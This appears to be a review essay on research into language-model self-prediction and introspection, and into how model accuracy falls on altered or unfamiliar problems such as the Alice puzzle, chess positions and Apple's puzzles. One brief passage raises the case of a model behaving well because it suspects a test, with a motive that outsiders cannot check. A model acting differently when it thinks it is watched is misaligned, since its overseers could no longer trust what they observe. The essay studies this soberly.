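Some evidence suggests that models represent how hard a problem is for them specifically, which can differ from how hard it is in general. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* used problems that both people and models had attempted, and found that the difficulty encoded in a model's internal state was specific to that model and distinct from difficulty for humans. Kadavath and colleagues had already worried that P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is in general, so they compared two models trained on different data. On questions that just one of the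 two got right, each model's forecast was higher when it was the one that succeeded, but only by about six percentage points.

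## Whether self-prediction shows self-knowledge

A prediction about oneself can be right without self-knowledge. Someone who has watched a colleague order coffee every morning for a year can predict tomorrow's order about as well as the colleague can. To test for privileged access, researchers compare a model with an outside observer who has the same record of the model's behaviour. After special training, some large models predict their own short answers better than such an observer does. On several other tasks the observer does just as well, and even a clear advantage does not settle whether the model is aware of anything going on inside it.

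### The cross-prediction test

Binder and colleagues had two models compete to predict one of them. Call the model whose behaviour they wanted to predict A and the outsider B. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers collect A's answers to many prompts and turn them into questions about A, such as what the second letter of its answer would be.
2. They train A on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers.
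3. They train B on the same number and mixture of questions about A.
4. A and B both predict A's answers to kinds of prompt that neither has trained on.

If A had learned about itself only from these examples, B should predict A's behaviour as well as A does. If A consistently predicts its own behaviour better, that suggests it is using information the examples don't contain.

The prompts included unfinished Wikipedia sentences, sequences of animals or numbers, exam questions and simple business decisions. Before the training, 32.6% of GPT-4o's forecasts were right, about what it would have scored by always giving the most common answer to each type of question. After the training, 49.4% were right.

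Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers with only 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted them with 36.6%. Each model did better on itself, so the gap can't be due to one of them being the better forecaster. GPT-4o didn't simply need more examples of Llama's answers either, because its accuracy levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point in predicting itself.

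Training might also have made A's behaviour simpler and easier to predict. The researchers checked this by choosing prompts on which A's answers were about as varied as before training, and A still had an advantage.

#### Forecasting a spread of answers

With random sampling, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for an animal and the model outputs "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" 70% of the time, so a calibrated forecast of that letter gives "a" a probability of 70%.

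Binder and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each prompt and measured the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the actual frequencies. For Llama's continuations of animal sequences, the gap was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after Llama was trained on its own answers. After the same training, GPT-4o's forecasts of Llama's answers were still off by 21.3 points. The training examples contained only Llama's most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama could not have copied the frequencies from them. Llama improved less on other kinds of question.

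#### Forecasts after a change in behaviour

The researchers then trained the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. None of these examples asked for a forecast. The training also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. Where its answer had changed, its forecasts matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. On yes-or-no questions about its choices, such as whether it would pick the option that brings in more money, 76% of the forecasts matched the new behaviour. If GPT-4o had memorised a description of itself, its forecasts should have kept matching the old behaviour.

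Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. When asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", it may first compute "Fuji" in its earlier layers and then extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the forecasts changed along with the behaviour, since both would come from the same computation. The researchers did not look inside the models to check.

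#### Where the advantage disappears

If a model predicts its answer by simulating it, it should do badly when the answer is too long to compute before the first word of the prediction. Consistent with this, the models failed to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, and GPT-4o was no better at predicting the third word of its output than if it had always guessed the most common answer.

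Some failures are harder to explain by length. In further experiments, Binder and colleagues asked models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer, and the models did no better than outsiders. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on broader tests of self-knowledge, such as coordinating with copies of the same model, so what the models learned was not general self-knowledge.

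### Does a model just resemble itself?

Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that this could give a model an advantage in predicting its own behaviour without any introspection. GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data and have different tendencies, so GPT-4o may have difficulty learning Llama's habits, as it would with any unfamiliar system.

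One study tested whether models have access to their own knowledge or only predict themselves as well as they would predict any similar model. It used 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. To measure each model's knowledge of grammar, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and also asked it which sentence was better. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match the probabilities of a very similar model.

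A model's judgements predicted a nearly identical model's probabilities about as well as its own, and the correlation never exceeded 0.25 in either case. The result was the same when models chose the likelier next word in Wikipedia articles, news stories and meaningless strings of words. The models usually picked the right sentence when asked, so they had understood the question, but they seemed to answer from general knowledge of grammar rather than from the probabilities they would use when writing.

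This shows that resemblance has to be controlled for, but not that it produced the 17-point gap between Llama and GPT-4o. Song and colleagues tested models without training in self-prediction and asked about sentence probabilities instead of the models' own answers. They suggest that the self-prediction training and the uncontrolled resemblance could both help explain the different results.

A near-twin is also an unusual outsider because it is so similar to Llama. It could predict Llama as well as Llama predicts itself by working out what its own answer would be, which would usually match Llama's. This would still be simulation, run on much the same machinery. A better experiment would train near-twins to predict one of them and score them only on prompts where their answers differ.

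### What anyone could read in the text

A model can also appear to know its own state when it is only inferring it from text that anyone could read. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description. Their example was a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low.

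Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever would also pass. They repeated the experiment with four GPT and Gemini models, varying the kind of sentence they asked for. The models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. Models also judged their own temperature no better than other models that were given the same prompt and sentence.

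They therefore propose a stricter criterion. A model introspects only if its process for learning about its internal states is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same or less computation. Reading a sentence and guessing the temperature fails this test, because anyone can do it with the same amount of computation. A model would pass if it could read off a fact about itself that others could establish only through a computationally intensive analysis of its internals.

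It is unclear how this criterion applies to behaviour forecasts. Anyone with access to Llama can find out what it would say by giving it the prompt, which takes about as much effort as asking for a forecast and is far more reliable than the forecasts, which were 48.5% accurate. Taken literally, the criterion would therefore disqualify them. But Song, Lederman and colleagues cite the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged self-access, so they presumably have in mind a third party who can't run the model.

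#### Predicting labels taken from internal states

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found the same problem in experiments that seem to require access to internal states. In these experiments, researchers calculate a label for each sentence from the model's internal state, show the model some labelled sentences and have it label new ones. Earlier researchers took success as a sign that the model could monitor its own activity.

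Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's initial representation of the words, before any layer had processed them, and it matched or beat the models' own predictions. In one task, the prompt contained a false statement, for example about the capital of France, and the label depended on whether that statement or the model's stored knowledge had more influence inside the model. The classifier saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome". On one version of the task, it was right 57% of the time for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with 48% for the model itself.

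They also constructed labels that still came from the internal state but no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the sentences. Accuracy fell to about the level of always giving the most common label. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for control in *In-Context Neurofeedback*. Models could not reliably change an internal state once the text no longer revealed which state it was.

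None of this overturns the cross-prediction results. Singh and colleagues ran their classifier on the label tasks, not on behaviour forecasts, and they accept that a model which simulates its own answer has privileged access. Their objection to calling this introspection concerns what the model represents about itself.

### Where outsiders catch up

If models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, one model can predict another's results by predicting its own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) looked for privileged knowledge that this agreement might hide. They used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe read the model's own internal state at the end of the question, and others read the internal states of different models given the same question. All the probes were trained on the same record of the first model's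 right and wrong answers.

Across all the questions, the outside probes did about as well as probes of the model's own state. Pairs of the three main models, which had seven to nine billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues then scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, probes of the model's own state did better for factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but had no advantage for mathematical ones.

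The difference makes sense because whether a model remembers a fact depends on what it retained from training, while the difficulty of a calculation can largely be judged from the problem itself. The advantage on factual questions was also absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, as it would if it came from the model retrieving the fact.

But the advantage closed only about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In a version of the analysis that included a larger model, the AUROC for Gemma on trivia works out to about 0.53 using its own state and 0.50, which is chance, using the best outside probe.

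The selection of questions also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If its probe has learned to treat signs that the outsider will answer correctly as signs that the other model will too, it will be wrong whenever the two disagree. This can lower the outsider's accuracy only if its internal state contains information specific to itself, so the result is still evidence that such information exists. The result doesn't show that a model uses this information when asked for a forecast.

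#### Predicting the effect of an edit

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) applied the cross-prediction test to more natural behaviour. The paper's system searches a model's responses for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, although the correct range is 2 to 11. When the system renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

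Such experiments produce questions with known answers, such as whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each on nearly 24,000 questions about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. On new questions, neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained predictors matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had read only the original exchange and had no training on either model.

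So a model can become much better at predicting its own behaviour without showing any sign of privileged access. An outsider could have learned the same things about the model, and much of what it learned may be general knowledge of how language models respond to prompts.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a study by Li and colleagues found the opposite with the same two models. In that study, the models learned to predict whether their answer would change if the researchers removed a hint planted in the prompt. The advantage may depend on details of the experiment. Or a model may have to learn its general tendencies before it can learn to use inside information, and this first step may take more examples when the questions are more varied.

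The models may also have failed because the task required too much simulation. To predict the effect of renaming the inputs, a model would have to simulate a paragraph of explanation for both versions of the prompt. The models that Binder and colleagues trained had already failed when they had to simulate much less. The models that gave the negative result were also far smaller than GPT-4o or Llama 70B. The result is therefore good evidence about this kind of question, but only weak evidence about whether a model can predict the second letter of its own answer.

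### Self-prediction without special training

Most people who use a model have not trained it to predict itself. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* tests what ordinary models can do. Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, gave 15 models three tasks:

- Predict which words would appear in their own list of five associations with a target word.
- Predict whether they would answer or refuse each of about 1,000 requests, some of them dangerous.
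- Rank four exam questions by how difficult they would find them, judged by whether they got the answer right and how many tokens they used.

OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall and was right 63% of the time on associations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable models in the group, scored only 32% on predicting refusals. Most models erred by predicting that they would refuse and then answering. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order of difficulty, compared with about 60% for smaller ones. Reasoning models were no better at this than comparable models without reasoning, although they answered more of the exam questions correctly.

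Ezra and colleagues compare all these scores with 50%, the score expected from random guessing. This baseline is too low for associations, because most of the offered words did not appear in the models' lists. A model that always predicted "no" would have beaten 50%, and might have beaten o4-mini. The benchmark also has no outside predictor for comparison, so even a good score would not have shown privileged access.

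Researchers asked a small Llama model for a question it would get wrong. It proposed "What is the capital of France?", then answered correctly when they asked it. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour poorly before Binder and colleagues trained it to do so.

#### The Delegate Game

A model's statements about itself may repeat what people have written about AI. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore had models make decisions that depend on self-knowledge, as researchers do with animals that can't report what they know. He tested 17 models released since early 2024.

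In the Delegate Game, the model is paired with a simulated teammate. It first receives 50 questions, along with its own answers and whether the teammate got each question right. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can detect which questions it can answer correctly should keep those and delegate the others.

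Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on the same questions in an earlier test. Because some questions simply look hard, he controlled for subject, type of answer, length and the share of characters that weren't letters, as well as human ratings of difficulty where he had them. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

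Many models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly, but the correlation was at most 0.3. Correct answers are an imperfect sign of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose token probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured uncertainty by how evenly the probability was spread over the answer options. The correlation between this measure and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better.

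The models also used misleading cues. Several delegated more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, even to a teammate that had been right every time. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough to beat both its own solo score and its teammate's. It beat the higher of the two by 5.4 percentage points on scientific questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

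The remaining correlations may come from an internal signal, but Ackerman controlled only for the cues he thought of. On trivia, the predictor that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on question text alone was often better than a probe of the model's internal state. A similar predictor, trained on each model's earlier results, would be a stronger control in the Delegate Game. In a conference summary of the study, Ackerman (2026) acknowledges that he can't fully exclude surface cues, or the possibility that developers taught the models facts about their own knowledge.

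#### The Second Chance Game

Knowing that you can answer a question is different from knowing what you will answer. In the Second Chance Game, the model gets a question it answered before, with its answer removed. The prompt states that the answer was wrong and that the model must choose a different one. To be sure of choosing a different answer, the model has to work out what its first answer was.

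Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the earlier answer had been "lost in transmission". If c is the share of answers a model changes in the game and n the share it changes in the neutral version, its score is

(c − n) / (1 − n)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. No model scored much above 0.5.

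A model could also change its answer by picking at random, choosing something implausible or making its choices more erratic. Ackerman checked for each of these:

- A model that picks at random should do no better than chance on questions it originally got wrong.
- A model that looks for implausible options shouldn't favour the answer that had been its second choice.
- A model that adds noise should spread its probability more evenly than before.

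He ran these checks on 12 models, using multiple-choice questions. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check on both the scientific and the factual questions. Grok 3 and Qwen 3 switched to their second choices, as self-modelling predicts, but their probabilities also became more spread out.

The three OpenAI models had not done especially well in the Delegate Game, so anticipating an answer and judging one's confidence in it seem to be separate skills. Neither resembles the skill tested in the self-knowledge condition of Ackerman's Ask, Tell and Pass game, where a model has to realise that it missed an event in a story. The Second Chance results fit simulation well. Rereading the question leads the model towards its original answer, which it then has to avoid. To do this, the model has to make some use of its own tendencies, but it need not represent them as its own.

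### Self-modelling and awareness

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) offers a reading that fits both Binder and colleagues' results and the objection about resemblance. On this reading, a model is better at modelling itself than at modelling other models because it has access to its own learned concepts, but it need not be explicitly aware of what it is doing. Lindsey would call this "self-modelling" and reserve "introspection" for access to one's current internal states.

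The reply is persuasive about what the cross-prediction test can show, but it starts from too general a claim. Karvonen and colleagues found that their models were no better at modelling themselves than at modelling each other, and Ashuach and colleagues found no advantage in mathematics.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state must influence the description internally, which excludes a model that infers its state from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. If researchers stimulate a model so that it is inclined to say "love", and it answers "I am thinking about love", it may not meet this last condition, because the inclination alone could have led it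 to finish the sentence that way.

To test this, Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to a model's computation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Given the pattern for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could reveal the concept. The two best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this about 20% of the time under the most favourable conditions. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment gives only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

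Singh and colleagues think that the models may only be noticing that something is unusual. They tested four open models, adding a condition that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone, without altering its internal state. The models often still reported an injected thought, even after being told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues summarise *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) as arguing that models detect an anomaly but cannot identify the concept. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, so their results are stronger evidence of a flaw in the experiment than of what those models were doing.

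Their more general point applies to every result about self-prediction. All of a model's answers depend on its internal states. A model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review, but nobody would say it is examining that representation. Likewise, a model that computes "Fuji" and reports the second letter, "u", uses its answer without necessarily representing it as an answer it would give.

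Three claims that sound alike therefore need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Closest result so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model can forecast itself accurately | It does better than guessing on new questions | Qwen3-8B predicting the effect of edits, though Llama-3.1-8B predicted them equally well |
| The model has an advantage over outsiders | It beats another model with the same record of its behaviour | GPT-4o and Llama 70B predicting their own short answers, which simulation could explain |
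| The model is aware of its own processing | Its report depends on a representation of its internal state, and not only on the state itself | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reporting injected concepts, which might be a response to anything unusual |

Accurate forecasts are enough for many purposes. A user deciding whether to delegate a task doesn't need to know how the model produced its forecast, provided that its forecasts stay accurate on new tasks. How the model produced its answer matters more when nobody can check it, for instance when a developer asks whether the model behaved well because it suspected a test. An outsider could run the model to answer most questions about its response to a prompt, such as what the second letter will be, but that wouldn't reveal an unstated motive. A good record on questions that people can check is weak support for the model's answers to the ones they can't,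 unless both kinds of answer rely on the same access to its internal states.

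## Whether performance carries over to altered and unfamiliar problems

Good performance on one kind of problem may not predict good performance on another. In studies from 2025 and 2026, models nearly always did worse as problems became less familiar, although models that reasoned before answering usually did better than those that didn't. The drop in accuracy is harder to explain, because researchers rarely know what a leading model learned from. They instead alter a well-known problem, train a model on data they made themselves, or estimate how closely a problem resembles common material.

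### Changing the details of a known problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) is an influential early example of altering known problems. It turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems lowered scores substantially. Changing the names and numbers lowered them less, and Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* that models such as GPT-4o still handled those versions well.

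Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied the same method to documents. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and replaced the people, places, dates and quantities with invented ones while keeping the logic intact. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means it made nearly 80% more errors. All nine models tested did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details.

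Only 1% to 3% of the models' errors on questions about the invented space programme were facts about Apollo, the mistake one would expect from simple recall. The models were therefore evidently using the document. Memory may still have raised the original scores, because a model that misread the real article could sometimes have remembered the right answer.

#### Alice's brothers

Nezhurina and colleagues used a much simpler problem. Suppose Alice has three brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has Alice's two sisters and Alice herself, so the answer is three. In general, if Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1, and the number of brothers doesn't matter.

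They wrote four versions with different numbers, none above seven, and gave each model every version at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, with 60 attempts at each. If it had an even chance of being right on each attempt, its scores would typically have been only about six percentage points away from 50%, so luck can't explain the difference.

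Three control questions about the same family checked for simpler difficulties:

- How many brothers does Alice's sister have?
- How many siblings does Alice have?
- How many girls are there in total?

Models that almost always failed the original problem did well on these controls, even though the answer to the last one is also M + 1, so they were able to do the addition and count Alice as a girl. The one step the controls leave out is looking at the family from the brother's side, where Alice becomes one of the sisters. Changes of viewpoint also caused trouble in altered false-belief stories. But a model that couldn't take this step should have failed all four versions, and GPT-4 failed only some.

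Publishing the problem soon made it less useful as a test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved nearly every version, as well as a copy in which Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a similar problem, not yet public, that featured both Alice and Bob. To see whether training on leaked problems could produce this pattern, the researchers trained a small Llama model on versions of the original. Its accuracy on the original rose from almost zero to almost perfect, but it still did poorly on the problem with both characters.

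They therefore tested reasoning models on less exposed problems, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. The table compares scores on that problem with scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that people find much harder.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
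| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8%, but its accuracy, like that of most of the reasoning models, varied widely between six versions of the problem that differed only in their numbers. Across the friends problem and two harder related problems, most of the larger reasoning models still averaged 30% to 60%, while the largest ordinary models stayed well below 20%. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70%. Scores for o1-preview varied much less between versions, but the paper describes o3-mini's variation as strong in one place and weak in another.

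If a model's accuracy swings when irrelevant numbers change, that is good evidence that it has no single reliable method for the problem. It may still have a sound method that it uses only some of the time, and Nezhurina and colleagues found fully correct reasoning in some answers from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They also acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse, so the result may apply more to puzzles of this kind than to reasoning in general.

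#### "None of the other answers"

In a multiple-choice test, a model may pick the right option because it has memorised it along with the question. To prevent this, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, replaced the right option with "None of the other answers". For example, a question about the capital of Australia might offer Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". The model can't pick Canberra from memory and has to reject all three cities.

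Altering the questions reduced the accuracy of 16 models by between 10% and 93%. Models trained to reason lost much less than the others, but a model's size did not reliably predict its loss. The researchers also compared MMLU, a public set of exam questions, with a private set. Models did slightly better on the private questions before the alteration, so leaked answers can't have been the main source of their ordinary scores. But accuracy fell further on the public questions after the alteration, which suggests that models had relied on memory for some of them.

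Several models scored below chance, which forgetting alone would not explain, because a model that had merely forgotten the answer would guess and score at about chance. These models must have favoured a wrong option or avoided "none of the above". Kadavath and colleagues had already found in 2022 that their model was biased against that option. The altered question is also harder. Someone who recognises Canberra can ignore the other cities, but if Canberra isn't listed, they have to be sure that every city listed is wrong. The change therefore alters the ability required, and people would probably lose marks too.

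### Training models on artificial data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) made all the training data for the models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, so they knew exactly what was new to those models. The models had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters and learned only to transform short strings of letters using two rules. One rule shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. The other moves the first letter to the end, so ABCD becomes BCDA. A typical problem has two steps, each applying one of the rules, and the model writes out the intermediate string before the final one.

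| Test problems | Intermediate string and answer both correct |
|---|---|
| Same combinations of rules as in training | 100% |
| A new combination of rules from training | 0.01% |
| One rule from training and one new rule | 0% |
| Only new rules | 0% |

The poor results in the last two rows are weak evidence against the models, because a model trained only on the alphabet rule has had no chance to learn what the other rule does, and a person in that position would also fail.

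The second row is more informative. In one version of this test, the models had practised every combination of rules except moving the first letter to the end twice. When asked to do that, they always wrote the intermediate string correctly and almost always got the final one wrong. But in training, the letter-moving rule had only been combined with the alphabet rule, and the models could have learned this pairing as part of the task. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, associations without exceptions misled models with a small vocabulary but not those with a larger one, so more varied training might have prevented the error.

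The models could also reach correct answers through incorrect steps. Suppose a model was trained only on the alphabet rule followed by the letter-moving rule, and the test reverses the order. The correct steps are ABCD, BCDA, OPQN, but the model writes ABCD, NOPQ, OPQN, following the order it was trained on. The order doesn't affect the final string, so the model's answers are all correct even though its intermediate strings are all wrong. Anyone who marked only the answers would think the model had adapted to the new order.

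Zhao and colleagues also varied the length of the problems and the format of the prompts. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five, often adding or dropping letters to reach four. Models trained on problems with a single number of steps failed on problems with any other number. Inserting a meaningless token into the prompt hurt performance more than deleting or replacing one, and changes to the letters or the rules affected performance more than changes to the rest of the prompt.

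They support these experiments with a theorem. Let Δ be the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap, let B be the largest possible error on a problem, and let n be the number of training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

The theorem gives an upper bound on the error, so it doesn't show that the error must grow as problems become less familiar. Once Δ reaches one half, the bound is at least B, which no error can exceed anyway. The theorem therefore puts no further limit on the error for the most unfamiliar problems, and the argument depends on the experiments.

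#### Do the results carry over to large models?

Small models trained only on letter strings may behave quite differently from a model trained on much of the internet, so Zhao and colleagues also trained two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of data. Both models' accuracy fell in much the same way when the task, length or format changed.

This answers only part of the objection. Further training on a narrow task may teach even a flexible large model the same narrow habits. Unlike the small models, a large model can also follow a plain-English explanation of a new rule. A better test would describe an unfamiliar rule in a sentence and ask the model to apply it twice.

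Even the trained models soon learned the new combinations once these made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. A large model's training text is so varied that it may include a few examples of almost anything a tester is likely to invent. Those examples would make the model more capable in practice, but they would also make it harder to find a problem that is new to it.

The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes another of the researchers' examples. A Gemini model reasoned correctly that 1776 was a leap year but then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. When the reporter tried the question, GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly. One question is weak evidence for either side, but it shows how quickly individual examples of failure can go out of date.

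### Measuring the distance from familiar problems

#### Chess positions

The chess study by Pleiss and colleagues used 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity, from common openings to pieces on random squares. A chess program measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move loses 0, and the maximum loss, also assigned to illegal moves, is 1,000. The results below are for models at their lowest reasoning settings.

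| Position | Gemini 3 Flash: average loss | Gemini 3 Flash: illegal moves | Claude Opus 4.6: average loss | Claude Opus 4.6: illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common opening | 14 | 0.2% | 35 | 2.2% |
| After random moves | 207 | 8.2% | 434 | 17.0% |
| Pieces on random squares | 729 | 51.6% | 830 | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all played worse as positions became less familiar. When pieces were placed randomly, even the models' legal moves were no better on average than legal moves chosen at random.

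The models may have played weaker moves in the unfamiliar positions simply because those positions were harder. Randomly placed pieces often attack one another, so a careless move does more damage. Pleiss and colleagues therefore treat the illegal moves as stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position and a player who has learned them should be able to follow them on an unfamiliar board. This is reasonable, but the models received the position as a line of text and had to work out where each piece stood. A model may already know which moves are legal in a common opening, but it has to reconstruct an unfamiliar position first. The researchers didn't test other ways of presenting the board.

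The researchers also counted a move as illegal if the model wrote it incorrectly. Claude made such notation errors in 14.4% of its answers, or about 216 of 1,500. It made only 96 illegal moves in the first two groups, so at least 120 of its 360 illegal moves in the third group must have been notation errors. These errors don't explain the gradient, because the overall findings held when the researchers used a second notation. But they make the third group's 72% rate of illegal moves a poor estimate of how often Claude broke the rules of chess.

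More reasoning helped GPT-5 in every type of position, cutting its average loss from about 51 to 12 in common openings and from about 846 to 299 with randomly placed pieces. Pleiss and colleagues emphasise that the loss with randomly placed pieces rose from 16 to 25 times the loss in common openings, and suggest that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. The ratio is misleading here because it grows as the loss in common openings approaches zero. If reasoning only helped the model retrieve what it had memorised, a reduction of nearly 550 points on boards it had almost certainly never seen would be hard to explain. The model still lost about the value of a knight or bishop per move on those boards, on average, so its reasoning was far from reliable.

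#### Three ways for a mathematics problem to be new

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, generated mathematics problems that differ from the training problems in one of three ways:

- *Exploratory* problems need a familiar method on a larger case. A model practises counting rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then has to count them in a twelve-sided figure.
- *Compositional* problems combine two familiar methods. A model practises finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, then has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.
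- *Transformative* problems make the familiar method impractical. A model practises counting the words it can spell with a few letters by going through the cases. It then has to count words of length n when it has n − 1 copies each of three letters. The quick way is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems at a time. Its accuracy improved most on exploratory problems. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points at a harder level. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points respectively.

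Training raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on compositional problems, which combine two skills, usually rose little or not at all. For example, it did not rise on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots.

Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed close to zero. But on those about matrices, it fell from 70% to 40% after the model practised the standard method, possibly because the model applied that method where it no longer worked.

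Unlike tests of commercial models, this design can show what a model gained from a known set of practice problems. The experiment used small models and little training, so it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can lead to new methods. Much larger systems have since solved open mathematical problems.

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini without further training. All four did very well on the easiest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero on the hardest. As matrix problems became harder, the share of DeepSeek-R1's text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and it guessed more often. Yet the calculations it did carry out became more accurate, so it may have failed partly because it stopped applying a method it could use.

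### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A model may score lower on new problems because they are harder, need a longer answer than it would write, or have no solution. Researchers have to rule out these explanations before concluding that the model matches patterns. A dispute over a study by Apple concerned these explanations.

#### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

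Thinking models did better than non-thinking ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to near zero on larger ones. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the thinking models began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve problems.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, raised two main objections. The first was that some River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, but the study used a three-person boat for these larger groups too. A model that correctly recognised such a puzzle as impossible would have received no marks.

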